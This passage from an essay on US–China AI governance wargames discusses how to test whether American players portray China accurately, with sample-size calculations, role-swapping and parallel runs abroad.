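For now, models are better suited to rehearsal. An organiser could run a scenario several hundred times overnight to find gaps in the rules, or to see how much the ending changes when China opens with an offer instead of a threat. To find out whether a model plays China accurately, somebody would have to compare it with Chinese players, whom the organiser couldn't recruit.

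### What would a proper test look like?

Suppose a scenario gives the United States and China a draft agreement on inspecting data centres, followed by several opportunities to cheat. The main result is whether the agreement is still in force at the end. Organisers could fill the two teams in four ways:

| Who plays the United States | Who plays China | What these runs represent |
|---|---|---|
| Americans | Americans | A typical exercise in Washington |
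| Americans | Chinese people | The closest match to real talks |
| Chinese people | Chinese people | A similar exercise in Beijing |
| Chinese people | Americans | Both sides in each other's role |

The most useful comparison is between the first two rows, because they differ only in who plays China. If the agreement survives in 60 percent of the all-American runs and 40 percent of the mixed ones, the usual exercise makes agreements look 20 percentage points more likely to survive than they are when Chinese players take part. The last row helps separate the effect of the role from the effect of the person playing it. If Americans playing China act much like Chinese people playing China, the situation probably explains their choices.

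How many runs would this take? Researchers usually want an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference and accept a 5 percent risk of a false alarm when there is none. For results near 50 percent, the number of runs in each of the two groups is roughly

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / *d*² = 3.92 / *d*²

where *d* is the true difference, 1.96 comes from the 5 percent risk and 0.84 from the 80 percent chance. A 20-point difference makes *d* equal to 0.2, so *n* is 3.92 / 0.04 = 98.

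| True difference | Runs in each group | Runs in total |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 392 | 784 |
| 20 points | 98 | 196 |
| 30 points | 44 | 88 |
| 40 points | 25 | 50 |

With eight players and four hours per run, 196 runs would take 6,272 person-hours, compared with a little over 1,400 for RAND's 52 runs. If half of the 43 Intelligence Rising games had been all-American and half mixed, they could have reliably revealed only a difference of about 43 points or more. The true difference may be smaller than 20 points, since Americans and Chinese people differed by about 10 in recent prisoner's dilemma games.

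The sample size is the number of runs, because the eight people in a run produce one agreement between them. Counting players instead would make the sample look eight times larger. Scoring several decisions per run helps somewhat. If decisions in the same run have a correlation of 0.5, six of them carry as much information as 1.7 independent ones, so the organisers would need about 57 runs per group instead of 98.

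Before every turn, each player should privately write down how likely the other side is to comply, which would help explain any difference between Chinese and American players. If Chinese participants playing China cheat more often than Americans playing China, and also expect more cheating from the United States, then expectations are a likely cause, and inspections might help. If both groups expect the same amount of cheating, the difference probably lies in what they value or think permissible. Organisers should also record offers, violations, retaliation and whether the players already knew each other. Referees from both countries could rule on each move separately, which would show how often they disagree.

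Nobody can assign nationality at random, so the two groups need to be similar in age, profession and experience. Teams could exchange written moves through translators, to avoid giving native English speakers an advantage. Written moves would also let the organisers hide the other team's nationality in half of the mixed runs. If the difference disappears in those runs, players were responding to what they believed the other team's nationality was.

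Getting players to speak candidly may be the hardest part. A Chinese academic who expects an official to read the transcript may play China as official statements describe it, and an American official with a security clearance may be just as careful. Anonymity would only partly solve this problem.

### Cheaper remedies

Few organisers can run an exercise 196 times. The easiest improvement is to have a China specialist play China, as the Hoover Institution did with some of its players. This does more to correct ignorance about China than the tendency to assume that Beijing thinks as the player does. Specialists also disagree, so an organiser could have two with opposing views play China in separate runs. If the agreement survives with one and collapses with the other, the organiser should report that the result depends on a disputed reading of Beijing.

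Having players swap roles takes little effort. *A Wargame to Take Taiwan, from China's Perspective* (War on the Rocks, 2025) describes an exercise in August 2025 in which 25 international experts spent two days at Syracuse University planning an invasion of Taiwan from Beijing's point of view. They came to doubt the standard American scenario of a huge landing and strikes on American bases. The plan they found most plausible combined precision strikes on Taiwan's military with generous terms for surrender, so that Americans would see no reason to fight.

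Vermilion China's *Struggling Through the Problem Set* replied that teams playing China are often already wary of drawing Washington in, and that part of the argument rests on a misreading of history. Both sides were reasoning about China from outside. Swapping roles can help players find plans that nobody had considered, but it can't show which plan Beijing prefers.

Organisers could also swap roles halfway through an AI exercise. The American team makes an offer, the teams switch, and the players who wrote the offer decide whether China should accept it. If they refuse their own terms, they have learned something about the offer even if they know little about China.

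Parallel runs abroad would probably give the most insight for the effort. A Chinese university could run the same scenario with its own students or researchers in every role, and the two organisers could exchange results. Nobody would need a visa, and everyone could play in their own language. The comparison would show whether the two groups break agreements at different points, and how each portrays the other. It wouldn't show what happens when the groups meet, which matters because mixed pairs of negotiators sometimes do worse than same-nationality pairs from either country.

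If no Chinese partner is available, organisers can write several versions of China and assign them at random. Lamparth and colleagues did this with two versions. One version might accept any deal that leaves it better off, another might reject unequal terms, and a third might sign and then test the limits. An agreement that holds up against all three deserves more confidence than one that holds up in ten runs against the same version.
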